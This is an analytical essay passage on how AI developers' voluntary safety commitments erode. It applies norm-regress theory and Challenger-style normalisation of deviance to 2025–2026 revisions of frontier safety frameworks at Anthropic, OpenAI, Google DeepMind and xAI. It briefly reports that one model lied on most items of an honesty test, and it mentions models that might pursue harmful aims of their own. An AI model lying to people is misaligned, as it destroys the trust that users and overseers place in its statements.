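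## How adopted safety norms weaken

Clear rules help only as long as a company keeps them, and a company can change rules it set for itself. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened promises about what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle ends with internalisation, so it has no stage in which an adopted norm weakens. Other scholars have since tried to explain how an accepted norm can decline.

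### Revisionists and unpunished breaches

The political scientist Ryder McKeown described the life cycle of norms in reverse in *Norm regress*, a 2007 thesis that became a journal article in 2009. Norm revisionists, the opposite of norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade people that an accepted norm no longer suits the circumstances. His example is the prohibition of torture in the United States after September 2001. Members of the Bush administration presented torture as a necessary tool against terrorists, much of the public came to accept it, and the norm lost legitimacy in a country that had been its most important supporter.

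Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, objected in *Death to Norms* (2012), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that McKeown relied too much on the American public's apathy as evidence, when other governments' reactions would reveal more about an international norm. But she agreed that openly claiming a norm doesn't apply differs from breaking it and denying the breach. Unlike a denial, which leaves the standard in place, an open claim gives others an argument they can reuse.

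Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm can also disappear when someone breaks it, nobody punishes the breach, others follow, and people eventually stop calling it a breach. Their *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) uses six cases to examine why some norms die while others only shrink. They argue that when the challengers are stronger than the defenders, a precise norm in changing circumstances tends to die because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a narrower scope. By this reasoning, fierce competition threatens a promise to stop at a stated threshold more than a general promise to test.

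Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think reports of norm death are usually wrong. They re-examined four supposedly dead or dying norms, including those against torture and the use of mercenaries, and concluded that people had modified or replaced them, or no longer needed them. They also warn against judging a norm by compliance alone, since compliance rises and falls. This caution is useful for AI, where the norm is only a few years old.

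### Disputes over application and over validity

Some disputes damage a norm more than others. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Disputes over application concern whether the norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there, while disputes over validity concern whether anyone should have the obligation at all.

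Their example of a dispute over application is the "responsibility to protect", which United Nations members adopted in 2005. It requires states to protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and says other countries should step in if a state fails. When a cyclone struck Myanmar and the military government rejected foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the norm, but other governments refused. The dispute made it clearer that the norm generally doesn't cover natural disasters, without anyone having to reject the norm itself.

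After the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, Japan defended its hunts as scientific research, which the rules allowed. During the 1990s, however, whaling countries increasingly argued that the ban itself was unjustified, since some species were not endangered. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this partly on campaigners whose threats of sanctions and refusal to compromise turned whaling into a matter of principle, and partly on the lack of a body that could settle what the rules meant. Norway and Iceland resumed commercial whaling, but on a small scale, together catching 516 minke whales in 2012. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling.

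Two cases are thin evidence, but Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later found the same pattern in more contemporary and historical cases (*International Norm Disputes*, 2023). They added that disputes over application are harmless only if they don't become permanent.

AI developers had at least six disputes over application between March 2025 and March 2026. Three concerned whether a Gemini model was "experimental", whether GPT-4.1 was "frontier" and whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed its own system card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three more:

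- xAI had ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Grok Code Fast 1 lied 71.9% of the time, and xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model.
- Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It had promised new evaluations after a material improvement, but said that its existing ones applied. It later added that it had run further tests.
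- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, which seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods.

None of these disputes had to harm the norm on its own, but as with whaling, nobody had the authority to settle them. If companies find a new exception whenever the norm is inconvenient for a release, the disputes never end and the norm stops constraining anyone.

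### The *Challenger* launch and normalisation of deviance

A standard can also weaken without anyone arguing against it. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that rubber seals called O-rings would fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

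The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the decision to launch Challenger the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had found and openly recorded O-ring erosion after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, NASA became more confident that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and by January 1986 engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas previously managers would have had to show that it was safe. Vaughan did not blame the decision on wrongdoing, because the people who approved the launch sincerely believed in it.

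The 24 safe shuttle missions before the *Challenger* disaster were weak evidence that the next launch would be safe. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a risk few people would knowingly accept, the probability of 24 safe launches in a row would be 38% (0.96²⁴). A run of AI releases without catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety, since each new model can do things that the earlier ones could not.

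*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind such failures and finds signs of each at AI companies:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past releases without disaster seem to prove that the next one is safe.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who make decisions.
- Oversight loses its independence, because companies define and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them. Boeing's employees similarly did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice.

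The argument is plausible but conceptual. The paper's three cases are *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, chosen because investigators documented them so thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so they show how drift can lead to an accident but not how often it does. Public inquiries rarely examine organisations that relax an overcautious rule and turn out to be right. The paper concedes that its evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that people in AI are more aware of the danger than NASA was.

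The paper's proposed study of policy revisions could help distinguish the two explanations. Revisions should come after new information about safety if companies are learning, and after competitive events if standards are drifting.

### Old and new wording

Anthropic made the most prominent revision openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

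The table compares this change with others, using details from Stelling and colleagues for Google DeepMind and xAI.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | No duty to pause alone |
| OpenAI | No clause about competitors | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
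| Google DeepMind, on release decisions | No clause about competitors | May consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models |
| Google DeepMind, on AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold of substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| xAI | Outside red teams test its safeguards | May give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |

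One reason Anthropic gave was that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

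Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found such a warning in the previous version, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Still, Anthropic had gained trust from a promise that sounded firm, and competition was foreseeable, since ARC Evals had discussed the problem in 2023. Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

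Under its clause, OpenAI would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had already warned that some precautions work only if rivals take them too, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for its new wording. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, so a dangerous model could fall below it if a competitor's model was already just as dangerous.

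The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that all four leading developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. They called this a "moving goalpost", and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel's judgement is therefore worth checking against the wording of the pledges, and Anthropic's wording clearly supports it. The same reviewers still gave Anthropic's weakened framework a B−, the highest grade of the nine companies.

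### How two companies can lower a standard together

Clauses that tie a company's safety limit to its competitors' models can lower everyone's standard even if every company obeys its own policy. Suppose companies A and B each release a model that answers 10 out of every 100 dangerous requests. Each has promised to keep its models at or below 10, but may go higher if its model answers at most 2 more than the rival's latest model. Both would like looser safeguards, which cost less and annoy fewer customers.

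| Release | Company | Rival's latest model answers | New model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | B | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | B | 16 | 18 |

After ten releases the figure is 30, three times what both companies originally promised. At every step the company could truthfully say it had added only a small risk relative to its competitor, so an auditor would find no breach.

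Whether a standard recovers from a mistake can depend on small differences in wording. If each company may only match its rival, the standard stays the same until one of them makes a mistake. If A accidentally releases a model that answers 20, B may do the same, and A then no longer has to return to 10. If each must stay safer than its rival, as OpenAI promised, B may go no higher than 19, and A must then come down to 18. The standard eventually recovers, provided that both companies have the same clause and measure safeguards in the same way. Real companies have no agreed scale, so each would largely decide for itself what counted as "comparable" or "marginal".

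The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexible thresholds by arguing that fixed ones could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. This argument has some merit for misuse, because refusing to help criminals prevents little harm if they can already get the same help from another model. It doesn't work for a model that might pursue harmful aims of its own, because that model adds a new danger whatever competitors have released.

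### Weaker testing or weaker consequences

Most of these revisions affected the highest of the five levels of adoption, where test results change release decisions. The record on testing itself is more mixed. Anthropic added risk reports and external review when it dropped the pause, and it later gave METR much closer access. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had increased internal and external evaluations. But xAI withdrew its promise of outside red-teaming, and OpenAI had cut some testing from months to days by April 2025.

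A company can also act on a result without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping its commitment. But without a promise, outsiders can't predict such decisions, and competitors have less reason to expect the company to match their restraint.

Karnofsky argues that a severe consequence can even make the test unreliable. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. The argument is good because testers often have to interpret ambiguous results, and their employer's survival shouldn't depend on the interpretation. Yet outside testers with access to the records could reduce the pressure without removing the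 consequence, and removing it gives managers less reason to pay attention to the result.

The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Percy and Sandholtz would probably call this a modified norm. It requires much less of any one company, since each can keep going until all the others agree.

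### Telling refinement from retreat

Some revisions are improvements. Developers wrote the first frameworks with little experience of testing, and a company that never changed its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned since. To judge a revision, a reader can apply both the old and new rules to the company's next model. If the old rule would have required a delay and the new one doesn't, the company has loosened its commitment, even if the revision improved the framework in other ways.

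Changes in wording can also weaken a norm. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold gave a doubling as an example, which an outsider could at least try to check, but the newer phrase "historical rates" could mean almost anything. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework. Changes like these seldom reflect new knowledge about risk, because a company that had learned more could usually be more specific.

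Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind, the only two companies that revised their frameworks during the main part of the study, had both weakened commitments without clear justification. Two companies are too few to show how common this is. The researchers also concentrated on changes that lowered scores, and a fair count would include changes that raised them. For example, Google DeepMind's framework gained coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use. A company may also keep stricter rules internally than it publishes.

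Anthropic's revision shows that explaining a change doesn't settle whether it is refinement or drift. The company explained itself far better than the other two, but many of its reasons concerned competitors and politics, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* would treat as a sign of drift. The new reporting duties look like refinement, but dropping the commitment to pause was a retreat, which the company openly defended. By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times and published a marked-up copy showing the changes each time, but it listed no such copy for version 3.0.

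California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. But Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. That document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic therefore probably has no legal duty to explain further changes to its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.
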